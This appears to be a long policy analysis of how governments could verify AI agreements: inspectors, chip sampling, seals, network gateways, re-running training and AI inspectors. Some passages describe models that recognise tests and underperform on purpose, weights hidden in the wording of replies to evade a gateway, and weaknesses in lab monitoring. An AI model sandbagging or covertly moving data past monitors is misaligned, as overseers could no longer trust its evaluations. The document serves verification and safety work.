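In the earlier example based on Coe and Vaynman's model, monitoring had to catch at least 33% of secret attempts to cheat in order to deter them, which would take 14 visits a year. When success was worth more to the cheater, the minimum rose to 61%, which would take 25 visits. A violation spread across several sites is easier to catch. If four of the 40 sites were breaking the rules, ten random visits would have a 70% chance of finding at least one of them.

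Inspectors who live at a site can also catch brief violations. The INF Treaty gave each side one permanent post, the Americans at a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, and the Soviets at a rocket motor plant in Magna, Utah. From July 1988, according to the Federation of American Scientists, up to 30 inspectors at each post lived outside the plant gates and checked departing vehicles. They did not enter the plants. At Votkinsk, they stopped any vehicle large enough to carry a stage of the banned SS-20 missile and could have up to eight missile canisters opened each year. The American mission was due to last 13 years but continued longer under START, according to The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*.

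Inspection equipment was slow to arrive at Votkinsk. American and Soviet officials discussed equipment, housing and logistics in week-long sessions in the spring of 1988, according to the Federation of American Scientists. But the first inspectors had only clipboards, The American Conservative reports. Installing their data center took nearly ten months, and they soon gave up on the rail scales meant to distinguish loaded railcars from empty ones because the scales were too complicated to maintain. CargoScan, the X-ray machine used to distinguish banned missiles from permitted ones, was not ready until February 1990, 20 months after the inspectors arrived.

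Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, US inspectors at the Soviet missile plant in Votkinsk waited 20 months for their X-ray scanner, and even then the two sides disagreed about whether it worked. In March 1990, during that dispute, a Soviet intercontinental missile left the plant. Lifflander (2015) calls the episode a rare low point in carrying out the treaty. A training run takes about three months, so AI inspectors who waited as long for their instruments could miss several generations of models. Governments would need to choose and test the equipment together before a deal took effect.

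Stationing resident inspectors at data centers also takes a lot of people. Thirty inspectors at each of 40 sites would come to 1,200, while the IAEA covers the whole world's nuclear sites with a few hundred. Fewer than 30 per site may be enough. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes about five people, since a week has 168 hours, so 40 sites would need 200 inspectors. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two inspectors at each American nuclear power plant and accepts that no inspector will be there for much of the night.

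Combining resident observers with random inspections could be cheaper still. About 50 residents at the ten largest sites and one traveling team making ten random visits a year among the other 30 would have at least a 33% chance of catching a year-long violation at any given site.

### Where inspectors may go

Each step further into a site shows an inspector more and costs the host more.

| Place | What the inspector can learn | What the host gives away |
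|---|---|---|
| Gate | Which chips and equipment enter and leave | Suppliers and delivery dates |
| Machine hall | Number and type of chips, cabling, power use, whether seals are intact | Layout, cooling design and weak points |
| Control room | How many chips each job uses and for how long | Customers, schedules and spare capacity |
| Staff meetings | What the project is for and what has gone wrong | Research methods and plans |

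*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* applies the Votkinsk approach at data center gates, where inspectors would look for chips leaving the site. It estimates that governments could have this working in under two years, since data centers already have fences and cameras. An AI chip fits in a backpack, whereas a missile stage fills a railcar, so guards would have to search people and small parcels as well as trucks. That is intrusive at a site where contractors come and go every day. Gate inspections can protect a count of chips but not a model's weights, which can leave over the network.

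Inspectors in the machine hall can count chips, read their labels and follow the cables. Chips that train a single model have to exchange enormous amounts of data, so they need fast, expensive links to one another, whereas chips that answer customers' questions can work in smaller groups. A hall of 50,000 chips without fast links between the racks would be poorly suited to training a leading model. Inspectors can also compare the electricity meters with the number of chips, since a large gap would suggest equipment in a room they haven't seen. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests checking for hidden rooms, as the IAEA checks the design of nuclear plants. This is much easier during construction.

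An inspector can't tell what a computation is for by looking at the hardware. The chips look the same whether they are being used to design a drug or a successor to the model running on them. Power use gives some clues. In ordinary training, thousands of chips work and pause in step, so the load swings up and down, while demand from customers rises and falls with the time of day. But the power use of reinforcement learning looks more like that of a chatbot service, and a company could smooth out the swings. The control room shows the names of jobs, but the company chose those names. To learn the purpose, an inspector has to read documents and talk to researchers, which reveals the host's methods. Devices that check a computation automatically might do better than visual inspection.

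### Managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the most developed rules for letting inspectors in without showing them everything. Under "managed access," the host of a challenge inspection may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and displays, log off computers, and restrict chemical tests to whether a banned substance is present. It may also limit inspectors to a share of the buildings, as long as the inspectors choose which ones at random. If the host holds something back, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying.

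New START used a similar method to count warheads. The host could cover each warhead before inspectors looked inside a missile, so the inspectors could count the covered shapes without learning the warheads' design.

At a data center, the host could turn off the screens and cover customers' names and any unusual cooling equipment. Inspectors would then pick racks at random and see only the chips in them. If one rack belonged to a military customer, the host might refuse to open it and offer its purchase records and power readings instead. A rival would probably accept this for one rack, but would have good reason to worry if the same hall contained 200 such racks. A treaty could therefore cap the share of chips that the host may keep covered. At a site of 100,000 chips, a 2% cap would let the host cover 2,000, well below the roughly 8,000 needed to complete a hidden run of 10^26 operations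 in a year.

The convention also lets the host keep inspectors out of the site for up to 108 hours after they land, and it normally limits the inspection to 84 hours. In four and a half days, a company could stop a training run and delete its records, but it could hardly remove or rewire 100,000 chips. Managed access on those terms would therefore work much better for checking what hardware a site has than for checking how that hardware has been used.

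No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention requested a challenge inspection in its first 25 years, so there is little experience to draw on. The threat of inspection may have deterred violations, or governments may have thought a failed accusation would embarrass them.

### Checking chips by sampling

Inspectors can detect missing chips by checking a random sample instead of counting every chip. If a government has secretly removed 1% of the chips at a large site, checking 300 chips chosen at random from the declared list gives inspectors about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing.

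1. The chance that a single check finds a chip in its place is 0.99.
2. The chance that n checks all find their chips is 0.99ⁿ.
3. With 300 checks, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The inspectors find at least one missing chip about **95%** of the time.

The number of checks needed to detect a diversion with 95% confidence is about 3 divided by the share of chips missing, so a 1% diversion takes about 300 checks and a 0.1% diversion about 3,000. The number hardly depends on the size of the site, so 300 checks work about as well for 100,000 chips as for 20,000.

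Random sampling is much more precise than estimating from satellite images. Satellite estimates could miss nine or ten hidden runs in a country with a million chips. If a government moved 8,000 of those chips out of its declared sites, about 375 random checks across the country would have a 95% chance of detecting the move. Sampling can't detect chips that were never declared, so governments would still need sales and customs records.

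Inspecting chips in person is manageable. If it takes 15 minutes to open a server and read a serial number, ten inspectors could check 300 chips in a working day. They would have to choose the chips themselves at the last moment. They would also have to read the serial numbers off the hardware, because the host controls the software that reports them. Teams should visit several sites on the same day so that the host can't move chips between them.

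Some chips at any real site are always out for repair, so inspectors can't treat a single missing chip as proof of cheating. If 0.5% are missing at an honest site, 300 checks will turn up one or two. With 3,000 checks, inspectors would expect to find about 15 missing chips at the honest site and about 45 at a site that had diverted another 1%, and chance would rarely hide that difference. Ten inspectors would need about two weeks to make 3,000 checks.

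### Records, seals and reports

Inspectors can leave equipment behind to watch a site between visits. The IAEA puts numbered seals on containers and doors, and its cameras sit in housings that show whether anyone has opened them. One common metal seal has unique marks on its inner surface. Inspectors photograph the marks, attach the seal, and later collect it to compare the marks with the photograph. A host can break the seal but can't easily replace it without leaving evidence.

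*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expects inspectors to install their own cameras in data centers, pointed at the chips, to show whether anyone adds, removes or alters them. Seals would suit warehouses of spare chips and network links meant to stay disconnected. They would work badly on racks in use, because technicians open those so often for legitimate repairs that a broken seal would be weak evidence of tampering. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on about 16,000 chips.

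The IAEA also aims to detect the loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb, within about a month if the material is ready for use. An AI agreement would need its own quantity and detection time. Based on the earlier arithmetic, the quantity could be 8,000 H100s for now. Detecting a long hidden run within a month or two would leave a rival most of the run to respond. The governments would have to lower the quantity every year as algorithms improve.

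How much information an inspection leaks depends on the rules about recording. Under the INF Treaty, the host's escorts took photographs of doubtful items at the inspectors' request. A data center could follow that practice, ban phones and personal computers in the machine hall, and require inspectors to give the host a copy of every note. If inspectors leave with only a checklist of agreed facts, the host knows what its rival has learned.

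The two sides also need a process for resolving disagreements over reports. In the first year at Votkinsk, according to the Federation of American Scientists, problems went from the site to the two governments and then to the Special Verification Commission, a joint body in Geneva. In December 1989, the governments signed a memorandum that changed the equipment and procedures at both plants based on this experience. At a data center, monthly reports would be enough for most matters, but missing chips or a locked door would call for a report the same day.

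### Who may serve, and who can send them home

Host governments usually have a say over individual inspectors. The IAEA proposes names to each country, and the country can reject them. This protects the host against known spies, but it also lets the host remove the best inspectors. In 2023, Iran withdrew permission for several of the agency's most experienced inspectors, and the agency complained that this seriously affected its work. An AI agreement could limit the number of rejections a year, require a replacement within days, and have each side approve a long list of inspectors in advance.

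Protecting companies' secrets requires a second kind of vetting. Competitors would want to hire an inspector who has seen a laboratory's network design, so contracts could bar inspectors from working for any AI company for several years after they leave. That would make it even harder to recruit people who understand the work. Inspectors also need immunity from arrest, as diplomats have, or a host government could silence them with a criminal charge.

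### Outside auditors at American companies

No foreign government has inspectors in a leading AI company, and the nearest practice is domestic. On December 3, 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with the White House to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by December 31. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, the companies will also introduce controls to keep models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The auditors will address the fear that developers lose control of their AI, but they won't tell Beijing how many chips a company has or what the American government plans to do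 with its models.

Anthropic went further in October 2026, when it gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models, office space, equipment and access to internal systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Instead, it shows the evidence to outsiders and lets them publish their conclusions.

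The terms resemble managed access. According to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese report on the arrangement, METR's six-person team can't see customer data, legally privileged material or, in most cases, the internal design of the models. METR has to keep the six apart from its other staff. Anthropic can't block publication of the risk analysis, but it can remove certain kinds of confidential information and makes the final decision on what falls into those categories. METR is allowed to say what access it actually had.

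An earlier METR review showed how withheld evidence can change a judgment. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked under older terms. They read only the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing. The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough. The internal version also described past cases of worrying behavior and how the company's monitoring responded. 春夏冬 reports that these cases led the reviewers to think that the monitoring was weaker, and some routes to sabotage of safety research riskier, than the public evidence suggested. The reviewers recommended publishing four of the withheld items.

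A reader of the public report would have been too optimistic about the monitoring, and only access corrected the mistake. The correction would have been bad news for a nervous rival. A government that admits inspectors has to expect that some of their findings will be worse than what it has announced.

Redaction can also leave outsiders with a conclusion and little to support it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it to avoid speeding up other developers. METR published a list of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Americans who trust METR may find that sufficient, but a rival government almost certainly wouldn't, because the company that wanted a good result chose the inspector and decided what to redact. Under a treaty, a joint panel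 would have to settle disputes over redactions.

Auditors also need something definite to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies rarely make safety claims precise enough for an outsider to confirm or refute, and that training may only have taught models to do well on safety tests. Chip counts are much easier to audit, so international inspectors should probably start with those and audit safety later, when researchers have better tests.

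### Spying and capture

Inspectors sometimes spy on their hosts. In 1999, American officials acknowledged that US intelligence had used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications. This confirmed part of the fear that had led Iraq to obstruct the inspectors. Later inspectors everywhere had to work under the same suspicion, and governments also worry that inspectors' data will help someone choose bombing targets. A host can protect itself by examining all equipment before it enters, supplying the tools itself, or keeping two identical sets of tools, letting the inspectors choose one to use and taking the other apart.

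Inspectors can also grow too close to the people they inspect. The Moscow Times (2012) reports that the long posting at Votkinsk led to lasting friendships and even marriages, some of them with young women whom the Soviet Defense Ministry had hired as interpreters. That goodwill helped the two sides solve practical problems, but a security officer would worry that such relationships offer an obvious way to recruit an inspector.

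Domestic evaluators face the same risk. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to restrain it. METR works in a research center that also hosts some AI company staff, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access. METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers four companies, that its need for good relations with them influenced how it worked and which redactions it fought. Money can add to the pressure, since Anthropic directly pays another of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture.

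Inspectors from a rival government are less likely to grow too close to the staff they monitor, because their careers depend on their own side. But they can be too eager to find violations if doing so wins them promotion. American nuclear regulators limit resident inspectors to seven years at one plant to keep them from becoming too familiar with its staff. Given how fast AI changes, a year or two at a data center would probably be long enough.

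### Staged visits, harassment and expulsion

With 32 hours' notice of an inspection, a company can hide a training run by saving the half-trained model, filling the chips with harmless work, and resuming from the saved copy when the inspectors leave. It can't hide buildings, cables or tens of thousands of chips in that time. Short visits should therefore concentrate on hardware. To learn what the chips have been doing, inspectors should ask for continuous records, such as electricity readings since the last visit, and compare them with the power company's figures.

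Some hosts obstruct inspectors. In June 1991, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots when inspectors tried to stop a convoy carrying equipment from the country's secret nuclear program. That September, Iraq held a team in a Baghdad parking lot for four days because the inspectors would not hand over documents they had found. Milder methods, such as slow visas, are more likely between the United States and China, and they are harder to protest. An agreement could set a time limit for each step and count any longer delay as a refused inspection.

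A host country can end the arrangement by expelling the inspectors. In December 2002, North Korea broke the IAEA's seals at its Yongbyon nuclear complex, disabled the cameras and expelled the inspectors. It announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next month and tested a bomb in 2006. The inspectors could not have stopped North Korea from building a bomb, but their expulsion gave other governments early warning.

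Expelling inspectors is a weaker warning sign if innocent governments do it too. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 5% chance that a government is cheating, and that a cheat would expel inspectors 80% of the time. If an honest government would do so only 10% of the time, expulsion raises the rival's estimate to 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.095), or about 30%. In a crisis over Taiwan, an honest government might be far more likely to expel inspectors, out of fear that they were helping to plan an attack. If it would do so 40% of the time, the rival's estimate would rise only to about 10%. The rival would learn less from the expulsion and would lose its view of the site when it was most afraid.

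Governments could agree on a step short of expulsion, in which inspectors withdraw to a hotel or their embassy during a crisis and return on a fixed date. The cameras would keep running, which would give the rival some reason to wait. The declared site in the earlier example needs about 90 days to complete a large run, so a rival that loses its inspectors on the first day still has weeks to ask for them back before the model is finished. It would not have that time if the host expelled them near the end, so a rule requiring inspectors to stay through the last month of a declared run would be worth having despite the disputes it would cause.

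## Checking a model or training run without seeing its secrets

Inspectors can't see what chips are computing, and the documents that would explain it are the ones the host most wants to protect. Researchers have proposed methods in which the host's equipment produces evidence that other machines check, without any foreign official reading it. Most of these methods are still designs or small pilots, and no government has used one to check a rival.

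### Four claims to prove

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that drew on 18 expert interviews, divides the problem into four claims that a government would have to prove:

- the large-scale computing it declared is what it actually did;
- that work followed the rules;
- its known data centers did no other large-scale work;
- it has no hidden data centers.

A cheater will choose the claim that is easiest to fake. If monitors would catch a lie about any of the first three claims 90% of the time, but a hidden data center only 30% of the time, the whole system has about a 30% chance of catching a competent cheater. Counting chips is the main check for hidden data centers, while most of the technical methods help prove the other claims.

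The RAND paper identifies six largely independent ways to check compliance: security features built into chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, staff interviews, and spying. Whistleblowing, interviews and spying need no new technology because they rely on how hard it is for many people to keep a secret. OpenAI's GPT-4 paper listed 287 contributors, and Google's Gemini paper listed 1,254. As AI takes over more of the work, fewer people will know enough to expose a secret project.

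### Fingerprints and re-running

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, called a fingerprint. Changing one number in the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody can practically reconstruct a model from its fingerprint. A developer can therefore give a rival a model's fingerprint while keeping the model secret. If the developer later submits the model for checking, a matching fingerprint proves that it is the same file.

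Fingerprints also make it possible to check a training run:

1. The developer saves a copy of the model at regular intervals, as it does anyway in case of a crash. It hands over the fingerprints of each copy, the training code and the data.
2. After the run, the verifier (whoever is checking the claim) picks some intervals at random.
3. The developer loads the actual files for those intervals onto a secure computer, which starts from the earlier copy and repeats the training.
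4. If the result closely matches the later copy, that part of the record is probably genuine.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting the secure computer in a neutral data center that both governments build and guard, where neither can read the other's data.

Suppose a record has 2,000 intervals and the verifier repeats 60 of them. If 5% of the intervals are false, the chance of picking at least one false interval is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. The check takes 3% of the original computation, so 3,000 chips could do it in the time that 100,000 took to train the model.

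Random checks are unlikely to catch a single false interval in a training record. A cheater could splice together the records of two different runs, and 60 checks would have only a 3% chance of finding the join. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore suggests running tests that take little compute on every interval, such as looking for sudden jumps in the model's weights and checking whether the model has memorized data it has supposedly just seen. A cheater might also invent data that appears to lead to a model it trained some other way. The verifier can make this harder by requiring a random starting point and a random order for the data.

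Training data can't be put in a random order when the model generates it during reinforcement learning, so this defense doesn't cover a growing part of modern training. Researchers have tested such defenses in only a few experiments. Even when a developer is honest, re-running the training gives slightly different results because chips don't always do arithmetic in the same order, though the differences seem small compared with signs of cheating.

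### Signed reports from the chips

Chips could also keep records of their own work. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip, and a feature called secure boot stops the chip from loading unapproved system software. The approved software records which code, data and model the chip used and signs the record with the key. A signed record might show that the model with fingerprint A came from code B and data C. The chip also numbers the records, so the operator can't delete one without leaving a gap.

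Recent Nvidia chips already include confidential computing, which lets several parties put encrypted data into a machine that runs only a program they have all approved and releases only the result. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a demonstration by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the nonprofit OpenMined, in which the parties ran code on one another's private data without revealing the data. Harack thinks the technology is probably good enough for commercial models but not for state secrets, because its designers weren't trying to keep out a great power.

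Past failures are a reason to be cautious about relying on secure chips. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's certified security chips in 2020, and Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's security technologies in 2024. Beijing would also have to trust that Nvidia had not built in a way to forge signatures, and Washington would have to trust the same of Huawei. Engineers can check a chip by stripping it layer by layer, but that destroys it, so they can examine only a sample. Software updates can't fix some hardware flaws, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

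### Tapping the network and metering the power

Equipment outside the chips avoids some of these problems because it can be simple enough for both sides to inspect. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a gateway for the cables that connect a cluster to the outside world. It would work as follows:

1. The gateway changes the timing of each message and rewrites technical fields in which someone could hide a signal. It uses random numbers that both sides help to generate, so neither can choose them.
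2. It sends the verifier a fingerprint of the message, but not the message itself.
3. A passive optical splitter gives the operator a copy of everything going to the verifier, so the operator can confirm that only fingerprints are leaving.
4. Later, the verifier picks fingerprints at random, and the operator has to produce the matching messages inside a secure facility.

If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one, regardless of the amount of traffic. Cankaya and colleagues have not built the gateway, but they estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. The gateway would make it hard to send the results of secret work out of the cluster by cable, but it would not stop the work itself, and guards would still have to stop people from carrying the results out.

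Taps between the chips would reveal more about the computation. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calculates that a single tap could fill a one-terabyte drive in 0.1 to 10 seconds, so it could store only a sample of the data. Manufacturers would have to redesign some equipment to tap the fastest links.

Power meters give a rougher check on the whole site. The verifier estimates how many chip-hours the declared work needed and compares this with how long the chips ran. A large gap suggests undeclared work. The estimate is difficult because a chip may use less than 1% of its capacity on one job and about 90% on another.

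Measurements such as power use and network traffic can also help show whether a cluster is training AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites software that used them to identify AI training with 95% accuracy. Its accuracy falls when a developer spreads training across several providers, and power readings alone can't distinguish training from a climate simulation. If the software misread one hourly reading in 20, it would raise 36 false alarms in a 720-hour month for a cluster that wasn't training AI.

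### Proofs that reveal only whether a claim is true

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Alice wants to prove to Bob, who is color-blind, that two balls have different colors. Bob hides the balls behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Alice tells him whether he swapped them. They repeat this 20 times. If the balls were identical, Alice would have to guess, and her chance of being right every time would be about one in a million. Bob becomes convinced that the colors differ without learning what they are.

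Software converts an AI model's computation into a long list of equations. The developer then proves that it has numbers that satisfy all of them, without showing the verifier those numbers. The verifier doesn't have to trust the developer's chips. But producing such a proof can take thousands of times more computing than the original work, which makes the method impractical for checking the training of a leading model. It suits smaller claims, such as that a model with a certain fingerprint gave a certain answer.

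Harack and colleagues point out that proof of one computation doesn't show that the computer did nothing else. Even a zero-knowledge proof that took little compute could not, on its own, show that a cluster had trained no new model.

### Limits built into hardware

Governments could also make a cluster physically unsuitable for large training runs. Companies wire AI chips together in groups called pods, often with dozens of chips each. Running a model for customers needs little communication between pods, but training a leading model usually needs a lot, so inspectors could allow only slow links between pods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes such limits as relatively promising.

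A rough calculation shows how such a limit would work. Suppose the limit is one gigabit per second for each pod of 72 chips.

1. If each chip produces 460 tokens (pieces of words) per second, and each token takes about 200 bytes to send, the pod needs about 53 megabits per second. Customers would not notice the limit.
2. In a simple training method, each pod has to send an update as large as the model after every step. For a model with a trillion numbers of two bytes each, that takes about 4.4 hours.
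3. A run of 10,000 steps would therefore spend about **five years** sending updates.
4. If developers learned to compress the updates a hundredfold, the same run would spend less than **three weeks** sending them.

The limit would fail if developers learned to train efficiently over slow links, which Harack and colleagues see as a real possibility. The limit would also stop a company from switching the cluster to training when customer demand fell.

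A stronger limit would be to license chips, which would slow down or stop unless they regularly received a signed digital permit, so even a hidden cluster would become useless. But whoever issued the permits could shut down another country's AI, which is what a government that fears sabotage wants to prevent. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* discusses requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. It also describes a milder version in which the host issues the permits and the verifier can see but not block them.

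### AI inspectors

Some rules require judgment, such as a ban on a particular research method. The writers of a fixed test would have to anticipate every way of breaking the rule, while human inspectors would remember what they read. An AI agent can investigate as it goes and then be erased:

1. The two governments agree on a model and its instructions, and each keeps a fingerprint of both.
2. They load the model onto a computer with no outside connection, in a room that both sides guard, and check the fingerprints.
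3. The host gives the model access to its code, data and records.
4. The model reads them and runs further tests on anything suspicious.
5. It returns one of three answers: "complies," "violates" or "unclear."
6. Staff from both sides wipe or destroy the computer's memory.

An inspector that can give only one of three answers reveals less than two bits of information, so it could not leak a rival's training method even if someone had designed it to. A written report would make leaks much easier.

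In 2025, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* left open when AI agents would be capable and reliable enough to act as inspectors. AI now writes most of Anthropic's code, so reading code is probably no longer the main obstacle. Trusting the inspector is harder, because the host could hide text in its code to mislead it, and whoever trained it could have taught it to ignore certain violations. Each government could bring its own inspector and accept a verdict only if the two agreed, but the governments would need another way to settle disagreements.

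The verifier may have secrets too. Harack notes that a test of what a model knows about biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge. A host that saw the questions in advance could also train its model to pass. The host therefore needs to know what kind of information the test can release, but not necessarily the questions.

### How close the methods are to use

| Method | What it can show | Development so far | Main weakness |
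|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints and re-running | Declared training or service took place | A few experiments | Spliced or invented records |
| Signed chip records | Which code, data and model a chip used | Basic features on sale, private testing demonstrated | Trust in the chipmaker |
| Network gateway | What entered and left by cable | Detailed design | Work that stays inside |
| Power accounting | No large amount of work is missing | Meters exist, but the analysis is unsolved | Wide margins of error |
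| Zero-knowledge proofs | A computation gave a certain result | Practical for small computations | Cost, and silence about other work |
| Limits on links | The cluster is poorly suited to large training runs | Proposal | Better training over slow links |
| AI inspectors | Code or data follows a rule | Proposal | Manipulation of the inspector |

Harack and colleagues estimate that governments could design and install equipment outside the chips in as little as several months of focused work. New security features inside chips would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's supply. The researchers think states could verify rules on data center computing within a few years, given serious effort. These are forecasts for equipment that nobody has used at scale. Even the much simpler X-ray machine for the INF inspectors at Votkinsk arrived 20 months late.

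Cost may be less of an obstacle than time. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) roughly estimates that inspecting AI chips would cost about as much as nuclear inspections, or less, if the rules covered only very large projects. Research on verification has received little money. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counts $4.1 million in 2024 grants for one approach that uses devices attached to chips, which is roughly the price of 140 H100 chips.

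### Did the cluster train a new model last month?

Suppose a government wants to show that a site with 100,000 H100s spent the last 30 days serving customers. The site had 72 million chip-hours available, enough for a training run of about 10^26 operations at 40% of peak speed.

1. Before the month begins, inspectors count the chips, check the cables, and install a network gateway and power meters. The operator registers the fingerprint of the model it will use.
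2. During the month, the gateway records a fingerprint of every request and reply.
3. At the end, the operator declares that it sent customers 100 trillion tokens.
4. The verifier picks 3,200 replies at random. A neutral data center runs the same requests through the registered model and finds that the replies match.
5. Tests on identical chips show that the declared work needs 60 million chip-hours at the best known speed. The meters show that chips were idle or under repair for another 8 million.
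6. Subtracting both from 72 million leaves **4 million chip-hours** without an explanation.

Those chip-hours could reflect inefficient software or about 5.8 × 10^24 operations of secret training. The government has shown that its cluster didn't do a run of 10^26 or even 10^25 operations, but it hasn't ruled out a run larger than the one that produced DeepSeek-R1, which the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* puts at about 4 × 10^24. To rule out a run of 10^24 operations, the treaty's limit, the government would have to leave fewer than 700,000 chip-hours unexplained, or 1% of the total.

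A cheater would try to make the declared work seem larger. They could count the same reply several times, or claim to run inefficient software while running something faster. The verifier can limit duplicates, inspect the code and assume the work ran at the fastest known speed. But that assumption will make some honest, inefficient operators look guilty.

A better disguise would be to make training look like ordinary customer use. In reinforcement learning, the model spends much of its time producing answers, just as it does for customers. A front company could send practice problems as requests, collect the replies, and use them to improve a model at a small hidden site. The gateway's records would be accurate and the re-runs would match, so only the content of the requests and replies would look suspicious.

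*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* proposes software that scans all requests and replies for forbidden research. This method gives high confidence only if the software covers nearly all the chips that could do such work, because running a finished model takes relatively few chips. The software would also scan customers' private conversations.

If the cheater did train a model at the declared site, it might want to move it elsewhere. A model made of a trillion one-byte numbers contains 8 trillion bits, which the cheater could hide in the wording of 100 trillion tokens of replies, at about one bit per 12 tokens. Re-running the replies would expose the altered words if the chips gave exactly the same answers each time, but if answers normally vary, the changes could pass as chance. A technician could also carry the model out on a drive.

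Internet access also makes verification harder. Harack and colleagues warn that a model using outside tools can move data in and out in ways that verification may be unable to resolve. The operator could store every web page the model reads so that the neutral data center can repeat the work, but the verifier still wouldn't know who controls those pages. A cluster that answers simple questions would therefore be easier to verify than one that runs agents for customers.

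### What the methods can't settle

A government can prove that it has a powerful model by demonstrating it, but it can't prove in the same way that it has none. Harack and colleagues suggest relying on the limited supply of computing power, since the more of it a government can account for, the less it has left for secret work. This depends on finding all the relevant chips. *How to Catch a GPU* covers only specialized AI chips and leaves open whether consumer ones could also be used to break an agreement, but Harack and colleagues consider the best consumer graphics chips nearly as capable as specialized ones.

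Both sides also have to trust some of the equipment. To avoid relying on a single device, Harack and colleagues suggest that the operator, the verifier and a third party each supply a system that fingerprints the same traffic, and that an alert go out automatically if the results differ. A cheater would then have to corrupt all three systems in the same way. A mismatch would not reveal who was at fault, though, and an accidental equipment failure could look like cheating.

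Tests of what a model can do have a different weakness, because the model may recognize the test. *Loss of Oversight*, a UK AI Security Institute report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues that drew on 25 expert interviews, examines how AI systems may become harder to audit and monitor. A model that can spot a test could perform badly on purpose, either because its developer trained it to or because of its own aims. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that when a verifier tests a public product, a dishonest developer might also recognize the test from its prompts or internet address and fake the answers.

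Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and a test detects that ability 90% of the time. If the model passes, the rival's estimate falls to 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.8), or about 2%. If a model with the ability hides it half the time, the test detects it only 45% of the time, and a pass lowers the estimate to 0.11 ÷ (0.11 + 0.8), or about 12%. The rival in the earlier example attacked when its estimate was above 10%, so a pass would reassure it in the first case but not in the second.

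Verifiers can reduce this problem by relying more on evidence that the model can't influence, such as the amount of computing used to train it and its training data. They can also check its past replies to real customers, using the gateway's fingerprints to confirm that nobody has altered them. Those replies show how the model behaved in ordinary use, but not what it could do if asked for something no customer had requested.

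## Keeping disclosure from helping an attacker

Methods that return only a yes or a no protect a developer's secrets, but most transparency measures also reveal information about buildings, machinery and people. A list of sites, with their layouts and what they depend on, may therefore reassure a rival but also help it attack.

### The dilemma in numbers

In the earlier calculation, a rival attacked if p, its estimate of the chance of harm, was above c/(sV), where c is the cost of attacking, V the size of the harm and s the chance that sabotage works. Multiplying both sides by s gives a form that suits disclosure:

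**attack if p × s is greater than c/V**

With c at 10 and V at 200, the right-hand side is 5%. Suppose a rival puts p at 12% and s at 50%, so it is about to attack. The other government then gives the rival a full list of its own AI sites, which convinces the rival that p is only 8%.

| Situation | p | s | p × s | Threshold for p | Rival's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the list | 12% | 50% | 6% | 10% | Attack |
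| After a list that doesn't help an attacker | 8% | 50% | 4% | 10% | Hold back |
| After a list that does | 8% | 80% | 6.4% | 6.25% | Attack |

The detailed list leaves the host worse off than disclosing nothing, because it raises the rival's expected gain from attacking from 2 to 2.8. Before the disclosure, the rival expected to lose 24 by holding back and 22 by attacking. Afterward it expects to lose 16 by holding back and 13.2 by attacking.

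At a p of 8%, attacking is worthwhile once s is above 62.5%, so this government could publish a list that raised the rival's chance of success from 50% to 60% without making an attack worthwhile, but not one that raised it to 65%. In general, disclosure lowers the incentive to attack only if it reduces p by a larger factor than it raises s.

A government can roughly estimate how much a list would raise s. It can ask its own military planners to plan an attack on its data centers using only public information, then ask a different team to do the same with the draft declaration as well. If the second plan is much better, the government can remove the details that improved it. Estimating p is harder because it depends on what officials in another government believe.

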